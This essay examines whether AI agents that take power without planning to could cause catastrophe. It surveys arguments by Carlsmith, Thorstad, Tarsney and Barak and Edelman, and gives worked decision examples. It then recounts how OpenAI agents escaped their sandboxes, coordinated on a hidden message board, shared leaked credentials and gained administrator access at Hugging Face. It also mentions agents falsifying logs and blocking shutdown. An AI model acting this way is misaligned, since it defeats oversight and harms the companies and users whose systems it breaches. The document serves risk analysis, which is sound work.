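# Whether unplanned power accumulation by AI agents could reach catastrophic scale

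## What counts as unplanned power accumulation, and what would make it catastrophic?

Unplanned power accumulation happens when AI agents take more access, computing power, money, data or influence than people gave them because the extra helps with their current task, not because they plan to gain power. Researchers have long worried about AI systems that try to take control. Whether systems without that aim could lead to a similar outcome is a less familiar question, but it became a practical one in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents at the AI developer OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board that summer to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

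### Agents and power

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Each running copy is an instance, and a developer can run thousands at once. A model becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it uses to act over many steps. One agent's work on one task, from start to shutdown, is a run. Developers often confine a run to a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. An agent's horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing what to do. A coding agent has a short horizon if its choices depend only on whether a program passes its tests this afternoon, and a long one if they depend on how much computing power it will hold next year.

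In this debate, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes it as something that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. He adds that "options-seeking" might be less misleading than "power-seeking".

This definition leaves out motive. Suppose an agent fixing a bug in a billing program finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it. The agent can now read the payroll, delete the backups or open new accounts. It needs perhaps one of these abilities to fix the bug, but it has all of them, as would an intruder with the same password. The agent and the intruder differ in what they do with that access and how long they keep it.

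"More than people gave it" also needs a definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities its environment offers, from its permissions, meaning what someone has authorised it to do. Unplanned acquisition happens when an agent uses an affordance without permission, such as a password that it can read but that nobody said it could use. If nobody has written the permissions down, it can be hard to say whether the agent has taken anything.

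Unplanned acquisition overlaps with reward hacking, which is getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An agent that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes has hacked its reward without acquiring anything. If it breaks into another machine to copy the answers, it has hacked its reward and also gained access to that machine.

### Three ways for AI systems to gain power

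In the first case, an agent takes something extra to finish a job. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a small example in which an AI system for scientific research tried to edit the code that enforced a time limit on its actions. More time would have given it more computing power than its developers had allotted. The research task is enough to explain the attempt, without any further ambition.

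In the second, an agent follows a plan to gain control. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, imagines companies running hundreds of millions of copies of one model as workers. The model has concealed its goals. Its copies earn money, do research, multiply, and wait to take control until they have a decisive advantage over humans.

In the third, people hand power over willingly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes this as passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or because competitors do it, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. For example, a bank might let an agent approve its loans and, ten years later, employ nobody who could check them.

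Only the first case is unplanned accumulation, though its boundaries are less clear than in the examples. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. To keep the supply chain efficient, it might line up backup suppliers, prefer dedicated computers, and resist shutdown at critical moments. None of this requires a desire for power. But a system that keeps spare capacity for next month's problems is already planning beyond its current task, and with a long enough horizon the first case gradually becomes the second. A workable test is whether what the agent acquires would still be useful to it after the current task ended. The third case also contributes to the first, since every permission people grant an agent expands what it can reach from its legitimate position.

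### The standard argument, and what it assumes

The best-known argument for catastrophe is about planners. Carlsmith sets it out in six premises, each conditional on the ones before. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (research, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and whose picture of the world includes what gaining and keeping power would do.
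2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause something like $1 trillion of damage or more.
5. This power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
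6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the first premise 65%, the second 80% and the third 40%, and put the chance that all the argument's premises hold at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised that to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and they matter less than the argument's central step, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so an agent that pursues an objective its designers did not intend, and can work out that power would help, will by default try to get some.

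The first premise introduces systems that plan, and the next four are all about such systems. It is less clear how far ahead the agent must plan. Carlsmith does not formally require long-term objectives, but he treats long-term planners as the most dangerous type, because a long horizon leaves time to gain power and use it, and can justify temporary sacrifices such as behaving well in tests in order to be deployed. 80,000 Hours includes long-term goals in the first step of its version of the argument.

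The empirical literature has mostly taken the same approach. When Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies as evidence about loss of control, they considered only agents that acquire resources, preserve themselves and resist interference, and excluded systems that are merely unpredictable. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the outcome. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, so the grade is a poor guide to power accumulation by the agents of 2026, whether planned or unplanned.

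AI agents can have an incentive to control resources even without a plan to gain power. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying unseen, and the seekers only for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for handling the blocks and ramps around them, but the hiders learned to lock blocks into barricades, and then to lock the ramps before the seekers could reach them, because this helped them stay hidden. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning this involved, and the trainers were not trying to discourage it.

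In a footnote, he also sketches an argument that doesn't depend on planning. If a system reliably brings about some outcome across many circumstances, and taking power would bring about that outcome in a new circumstance, we should expect the system to take power there. He concedes that the argument is weaker if training has also selected against visible attempts to take power.

An agent that accumulates power without planning to mostly lacks a reason to keep it. Carlsmith defines the dangerous behaviour as active efforts to gain *and maintain* power, and he illustrates it with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. During certain storms, the system wrongly sends electricity only to town A and leaves town B dark. He considers this harmful but no threat to the entire future. He contrasts it with the system trying to hack into more computing resources to calculate better how to supply town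 A, or resisting people who try to take the grid away from it. The hacking fits unplanned acquisition almost exactly, while the resistance is an effort to keep power. Carlsmith can treat them together because a strategic planner would have reason to do both, but an agent without a plan may acquire power and never try to keep it.

The unplanned case therefore falls between his categories. He argues that systems that don't seek power at all can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and won't fight to keep that power when people step in. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem" before it reached an existential scale. An agent that gives itself administrator rights for an afternoon is no longer limited to the power it started with, but it may still give up those rights when people step in. Sceptics and worriers disagree about whether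 that is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and about whether an agent with a short horizon would take only a little power in the first place.

The later premises depend less on planning than they seem to. Disempowerment would be just as bad if nobody had intended it. Carlsmith also allows that misbehaviour by many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused, although he still has in mind systems that plan.

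### From a borrowed password to lost control

Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have made the most concrete attempt at a scale of severity. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and kept the 12 specific enough to price in dollars. They sorted these into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold taken from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control does maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

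Their chart uses a logarithmic scale that runs from 0, for a loss of one dollar, to 100, for a loss of $550 trillion. Each ten-point increase means a loss about thirty times as large. The $1.4 billion line falls at 62, and the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise would fall at about 81.

For want of better data they used the same dollar estimate on both axes, and for unplanned acquisition that is a real weakness. A copy of a model on a machine that nobody can find might cost nobody a cent for a year and still be impossible to remove. The chart would place it near the bottom on both counts. It makes more sense to order the rungs by what it would take to undo them:

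| What an agent or agents hold | What undoing it takes | Degree in Stix and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One borrowed credential | Someone changes the password | Deviation |
| Control of a company's systems | Staff rebuild the systems from clean backups, if the backups survive | Deviation, or bounded if losses pass $1.4 billion |
| Control of systems that a country depends on, such as its power grid | A national emergency effort | Bounded |
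| Copies on so many machines that nobody can find them all | A drastic reset, such as shutting down the internet | Bounded, at its upper end |
| Lasting control over what humanity can do | Nothing works | Strict |

Official definitions of "loss of control" set different thresholds for severity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a much higher threshold, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They argue that this would count under the European wording but not under the international report's 2025 definition,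 which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

In the most severe cases, it matters whether recovery would be costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response framework on this distinction, but cautions that impossible recovery would not necessarily mean extinction, since humanity could survive in a permanently marginal position.

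As a rough measure of harm to people, Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. An unplanned acquisition is catastrophic if it leads to harm on that scale, or if it pushes the loss of human control over AI systems past an irreversible threshold, after which people can no longer restore the earlier state without intolerable sacrifice. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because a stray copy that can never be recalled but sits idle forever does no harm. Catastrophe becomes likely at the fourth rung in the table, though the third could qualify if enough people were hurt.

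Power accumulation may also cross the catastrophic threshold before it does visible damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists "unauthorized resource acquisition" among seven warning signs. It grades the overall situation from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (corrective measures no longer work and harm is at scale). According to the institute's *Q&A* on warning shots, people can still intervene at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

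In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still held that current AI systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement came from the international report, published in February, before the Hugging Face break-in.

Whether a small unplanned acquisition could grow to catastrophic scale depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether anyone would notice it. An agent without a plan has little reason to hide what it takes, but somebody has to be looking. The second is whether the effects can be reversed, since an agent that doesn't try to keep a password may still have used it to do something that nobody can undo. The third is whether thousands of small acquisitions add up to a large one or stay scattered and harmless. The fourth is whether anyone can correct the faults that earlier agents revealed as fast as companies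 deploy more agents with wider permissions.

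## Why would power taken without a plan stay small?

An agent without a plan has no long-term use for power, so it seems to have no reason to gather much of it, hide it or defend it. At its strongest, the sceptical argument built on this has five premises:

1. **Limited aims call for limited means.** An agent that is only trying to finish today's task takes what today's task needs.
2. **Careless acquisitions are visible.** An agent with nothing to conceal leaves traces in logs, bills and lists of user accounts.
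3. **People can reverse what they can see.** They change the password, close the account or shut down the machine.
4. **Separate agents do not pool what they take.** A thousand agents that each hold a borrowed password are a thousand small problems, because no common aim joins them.
5. **Institutions learn from each incident.** A company that finds a hole closes it, and other companies hear about it.

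A sceptic can admit exceptions to one premise and keep the conclusion, because the other premises partly make up for them. If an agent takes far more than its task needs, someone can still notice and take it back, and an acquisition that nobody notices may be too small to matter. But the argument depends heavily on visibility, since nobody can reverse an acquisition or learn from it without finding it first.

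The last four premises are largely factual claims about how people monitor and deploy agents. The premise about limited aims is mostly a claim about incentives, and much of the argument over it predates the incidents of 2026.

### Power has to pay off in time

In a later essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, Carlsmith lists an "adequate time horizon" as one condition, meaning that the agent must care about consequences far enough ahead to have time to get the power and then use it. An agent can read a password in a configuration file and log in within seconds, but taking control of a government would take far longer than most tasks allow. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes left to finish a piece of code. Hacking into many extra computers might help in principle, but the agent might not have time.

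He thinks many of the tasks people want AI to do are so short that even a very competent agent would have little reason to acquire resources on a large scale. Other tasks require planning over years, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

However, the condition limits how much power an agent takes only indirectly, by limiting the time it has. As Carlsmith points out, how long a horizon an agent needs depends on how fast it can get and use the power. If agents become able to break into a data centre in an hour instead of a month, more of them will meet the condition without looking any further ahead. Some runs also leave plenty of time, as when the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face kept at it for days.

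### Barak and Edelman on short-term AI

Barak and Edelman make a more detailed case for short horizons in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, an essay written when GPT-3 was a leading language model. They attribute a goal to a system if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what the system has done. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and picking stocks for next week as short-term goals. Maximising a company's value over a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals.

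Barak and Edelman argue that AI systems could take control from people only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that some powerful AI systems will have long-term goals. The second is that in several key domains, *only* systems with long-term goals will be powerful. The second hypothesis matters because the people facing a scheming AI system would have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. If AI with short-term goals can do the engineering, the all-AI firm has an advantage only if its chief executive is much better at strategy than a human.

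Barak and Edelman argue that the further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more the result depends on chance, until a sophisticated forecast does no better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, complex models do far better than simple rules over a few days but are barely useful over longer periods. Barak and Edelman suspect that business and politics are similar. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. If raw information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, chief executives should come from the top 0.1% of scorers. This inference is shaky, because boards also choose leaders for experience, contacts and charm, which would lower their average test score even if intelligence helped a great deal.

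Barak and Edelman's argument about training bears more directly on unplanned acquisition. If developers train a system by reinforcement learning and reward it only after a long series of actions, each of which could lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, about 60% of ten-step attempts avoid one, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on objectives they can score quickly. They add that a long-term goal will consistently emerge from such training only if it is correlated with the short-term objective.

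Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI software developer that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests. Suppose that, once deployed, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score now and get easy scores from then on. They think this worry is unfounded, because training rewarded each task separately, not the total across tasks. Similarly, a language model that maximised its total score over a long text might print the same word forever, since the next word becomes very easy to predict after a few repetitions. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training scored one word at a time.

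If this is right, an agent has no reason to sacrifice anything now in order to hold more power next month, which is good support for the sceptics' first premise. But the agent could still be good at acquiring power now. Barak and Edelman expect AI to overtake people at hacking, which they class with engineering and science as a skill that does not need a leader's long view. Their short-term AI would therefore be excellent at breaking into computer systems, even without long-term plans. They also acknowledge that short-term systems carry many risks, and they prefer to defend against break-ins through prevention. People could use short-term AI to write software with mathematically proven security, which would help against human criminals too.

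### Ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people adapting along the way. For protection, they rely more on familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and restricted access than on giving models the right goals. A system would have to do well at low-stakes work before anyone trusted it with important decisions, and one that followed instructions without common sense would fail at that earlier work.

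This is a good reason to think that companies will not give control of a power grid to an agent that has just deleted a customer's database. But unplanned acquisition concerns access that nobody granted. An agent can pass every trial in its own job and still find a password to a system that nobody thought to test it on. Restricting access helps in that case too, provided the restrictions hold against the agent as well as against careless staff.

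### Thorstad's objection to the standard argument

Another sceptical argument does not depend on short horizons. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate under the name "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

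The weakest claim does not imply the others, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He argues that to get from the usefulness of power to catastrophe, someone has to show that AI agents would care so little about disempowering humanity that they would do it to gain power.

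One argument that AI agents could take power on a catastrophic scale starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the goals their designers intended. Thorstad accepts that this is difficult but questions whether the resulting errors would be large enough. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe would require a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or that values something else so much that the gains outweigh that harm. The known examples of goals going wrong are much milder. In one, designers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

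Thorstad notes that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A model's answer to an ethics question is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent, several hundred steps into a task, with a deadline and a restriction blocking its progress. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, whatever they would have said about hacking if asked. But that is far from disempowering humanity, so the incident supports Thorstad's middle claim without proving the strongest one.

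#### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Thorstad also criticizes a group of mathematical results known as power-seeking theorems, focusing on work published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state is roughly the value the agent could achieve from there if it acted perfectly, averaged over the different rewards it might have.

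Turner and colleagues' central theorem covers cases where everything an agent could do from state B has a counterpart among the things it could do from state A, once the states are relabelled. In those cases, A gives at least as much power as B under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it offers one option forever, and avoiding it is optimal under most shuffled reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

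Thorstad raises three objections:

- **The conclusion is about something else.** Avoiding shutdown helps to explain how an agent bent on taking control might succeed. It does not show that agents would want to take control. An agent might keep its options open in order to save the whales.
- **If the theorem did predict behaviour, the problem would have an easy fix.** Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so by the same theorem most agents should go there and stay. If that sounds absurd because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour to begin with.
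- **Shuffled values may not be values the agent could easily have had.** Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but that does not make him lucky to have escaped it. Training, like upbringing, does not draw values at random.

The last objection most weakens any attempt to predict what trained agents will do by counting possible goals. Thorstad claims only that these arguments fail to show that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and does not claim to have proved that the agents are safe.

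His critique has limited bearing on unplanned accumulation. An agent without a plan is by definition not seeking control over humanity, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false of such an agent. Sceptics can take this as support for their first premise, but it does not support the other four, because they do not concern how much power an agent pursues.

### When are more options better?

There is a small piece of mathematics that both sides can accept. Call a complete rule for how to act a policy, and suppose that an agent can choose from a set of policies Π₁. It then gains access to a larger set, Π₂, which contains everything in Π₁. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out, the best expected value it can attain cannot fall:

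best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁

New options don't leave an agent worse off, because it can ignore them and do what was best before. For example, an agent fixing a billing program loses nothing by having an administrator's password, since it doesn't have to use it.

The result holds only if the agent's objective and surroundings stay the same and every old option remains available, at its old value and with no added penalty. Acquiring resources in the real world usually breaks these conditions. It takes time the agent could have spent on the task, changes the agent's surroundings, and may provoke people to respond, for instance by ending the run. Once an agent has tried to break into a server, it may no longer be able to carry on as if nothing had happened. Even when these conditions hold, the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and a trained agent may not use its new options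 well.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. He gives the agent randomly generated goals, to represent our ignorance of its real ones, and assumes that it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that keeps all its old lotteries and adds new ones. If the new position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

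Money, energy and computing power raise an agent's chance of success at nearly anything, so it may run a risk to get them. Tarsney's agent will accept a chance of a bad outcome if that chance is small enough and the resources really improve its prospects.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that a result of this kind is true but uninteresting, because an ability gained without giving anything up is by definition never a drawback. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still be informative, and that this one covers survival and information as well as resources. But he accepts that almost every real choice means giving up some possibilities to gain others, and that his strictest measures of power then cannot rank the options.

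He also proves that no complete ranking by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Given a choice between two kinds of power, an agent that is happy with almost any outcome will choose the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please will choose the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes.

Tarsney thinks his results are most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. They are less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things. This fits the sceptics' view fairly well, but agents could still make many small acquisitions of power, where the risks may be negligible.

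### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of completing its task with the computing power it was given. If it takes a second cluster of machines without permission, the chance rises to 70%, but there is also some probability, q, that someone stops it. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and we assume for now that the agent cares only about this task.

If being stopped ends the run, taking the cluster is worth 0.7 × (1 − q), and leaving it alone is worth 0.4. The agent takes it if 0.7 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.4, which means that q must be below about 43%. The answer changes a lot with what happens to an agent that someone catches:

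| If someone stops the agent | It takes the cluster when q is below |
|---|---|
| It loses the cluster and carries on, still with a 40% chance | 100% |
| It carries on, but the lost time has cut its chance to 30% | 75% |
| The run ends and the task fails | 43% |
| The run ends, and the agent counts this as a loss as large as a success is a gain | 18% |

The top row describes a common arrangement, in which a sandbox blocks a forbidden action and lets the run continue. The agent then has no reason not to try the action, however likely it is to be blocked.

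Carlsmith's essay models an agent's decision to go rogue in a similar way. Besides the chance of success and the prize, he includes how satisfied the agent is with its best honest option and how much it dislikes both failing and what it would have to do along the way. This last dislike alone can be enough to stop the agent. If it dislikes using machines without permission by 0.3 or more on the same scale, the gain disappears and it leaves the cluster alone even when nobody is watching.

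#### How much would it take?

When an agent has a task it can finish, it soon stops benefiting from more power. Suppose it has two clusters and a 70% chance of success. Taking a third would raise that chance to 72% if the run continues, but would carry a 5% risk that someone ends the run. The overall chance of success would then fall to 0.72 × 0.95, or about 68%, so the agent stops at two clusters, as the sceptics' first premise predicts.

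An agent could instead be told to "get the highest score you can by this evening". In this example, the score starts at 40, and each doubling of computing power adds 5 points, with no upper limit, but carries a 5% risk of ending the run with a score of zero. Doubling is worthwhile as long as 0.95 × (score + 5) is greater than the current score, which is true until the score reaches 95, after eleven doublings. The agent has a 57% chance of getting that far without being stopped. If it does, it holds about 2,000 times the computing power it started with, even though its horizon is still this evening.

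The example's figures are invented, and real returns may shrink faster, but it still shows a gap in the premise. A short horizon limits how long power is useful to an agent. The amount that is useful depends on whether the task can be finished, how quickly extra resources stop helping, and how hard they are to get.

#### Why it has no reason to keep the cluster

Once the task is over, the agent has no reason to keep the cluster. The machines no longer improve its chance of success, and holding on to them would take effort, such as hiding the running programs or resisting the staff who come to reclaim the machines.

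An agent that takes power without a plan has no reason to give it back either. Logging out, deleting a copied password and closing a new account also take effort and don't raise its score. If the company's software cancels every credential at the end of a run, the agent's extra access ends then. Otherwise the access remains, and a later agent or a human intruder could find it.

The agent's indifference also depends on it giving no weight to later work. Suppose the effort and risk of keeping the cluster amount to a loss of 0.02, and keeping it would raise the chance of success on the next task by the same 0.3. An agent that gives the next task at least 7% of the weight of the present one then has a reason to keep the cluster. With ten such tasks ahead, weighted equally, less than 1% each is enough.

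### How short-term power could outgrow its task

Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay have described an agent that would never plan a takeover but might take part in one if the chance arose. Their example is a system that writes business plans. During training, the computer stored the system's current error in memory, and the system came to care only about making that number small before its present run ends. Usually it cannot change the number directly, so the best it can do is write good plans. It would never scheme to let a future run change the number, because it does not care about future runs. But because its plans are good, people give it money, staff and access to more machines over the years. One day it finds that it can seize the computers it runs on and set the number directly, and it does so.

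A system could be capable enough to exploit such an opening without having worked towards it, because even if earlier runs had foreseen the opening, they had nothing to gain from it. People monitoring for scheming would therefore have had none to detect until the last afternoon. This scenario is speculative and assumes that people have already handed over a great deal of power.

Power taken for a short-term reason can also last by accident. An agent that blocks its own shutdown to finish a report may disable a control that nobody repairs. An agent that copies itself to a second machine because the first is slow may leave the copy running. People may still have to deal with the effects a year later, even though neither agent had any use for power that far ahead. The sceptics' first premise is about what an agent has reason to take, which doesn't determine how long the effects last.

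Both replies are stronger when an agent can gain a lot of power easily and with little risk. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for an AI takeover assumes a system that could take over very easily, and in many different ways. Such a system can ignore the risk of failure and choose a route it doesn't mind taking, so even a slight benefit from power is enough reason to take over. In the worked example, this means that q and the costs are both close to zero. The same reasoning applies to a short-term agent if taking over is also fast. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that a superintelligent system could one day be in this position if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast, though he thinks people may well be able to avoid it. As long as gaining a lot of power stays slow, difficult and risky, the sceptics' first premise is much stronger.

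The premise also assumes that short-term agents remain short-term, but training them to correct a short-term fault may lengthen their horizons. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its software seems to run in the first hour, and the agent learns to falsify the error logs. Some weeks later the company finds out, labels those runs as bad behaviour and trains the agent not to repeat them. An agent that leaves the logs alone would do well in the new training, but so would one that falsifies them only in ways the company will not discover later. To do that, the second agent has to consider what investigators might find weeks after its run has ended.

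Barak and Edelman accept that training on short tasks could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals. Companies also have a motive to prevent it, since a firm whose agents falsify logs ends up with bad software and angry customers. That motive is weaker when someone else bears the damage, or when a quick round of retraining removes the visible failures and nobody can tell whether the remaining agent has long-term goals.

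## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Over three days in July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Each agent had its own exercise in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared, unsanctioned message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took less than 13 hours to get from the first of these servers to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

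The break-in is the largest documented case of agents taking access that nobody gave them. It is also hard to reconcile with the sceptics' first premise, that limited aims call for limited means, because the agents were at first only trying to pass a test.

### How much the investigators could see

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation on the same day, 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records what an agent did during a run and its chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works.

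OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. They could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. METR reports that, apart from the gaps it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

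Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. They could not question the internal research model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident.

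Despite these limits, the investigators' list of which agents took part is probably close to complete, because they traced nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had. Their findings about why agents took part are less certain, because they rest largely on one AI model's interpretation of another's notes.

### From a missing file to administrator access

The agents' habit of leaving each other notes began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on the internet, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran so that agents could install approved software packages. It failed, but left a file there.

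Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for one, although it thought a reply unlikely. From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own. They did not need to hack anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the notes continued.

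OpenAI believes the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training for teamwork. It trains some agents to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a channel, and training then reinforced the behaviour. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

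On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. One of them used this access to create a permanent administrator account. Over the next week, agents used the access to run commands inside the service and shared what they learned on the board. By 4 July, they were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

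### Six days in July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each had a limit on how much work it could do, and some could run for days before reaching it. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents got back onto the internet.

That evening, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using Artifactory at the same time, and it posted a plea for ideas there as a folder name. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents were already exchanging messages elsewhere in Artifactory. Its message board soon became far more popular than theirs. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

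On 9 July, agents got a more convenient route to the internet by taking over a computer that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face credentials (14, by OpenAI's count) that users had accidentally left exposed online. The agent posted them on the board, where any other agent could use them.

Early on 11 July, 38148c found a way to get private files from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the trick and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% took part. At about four in the afternoon, one agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. By the following morning, agents had administrator-level access in several clusters. They then downloaded four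 private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

The attack might have gone further if a large share of the agents on the board had not suddenly stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysts had ranked as its main coordinators had also stopped. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Activity had therefore already fallen when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

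### An impossible task and an imaginary check

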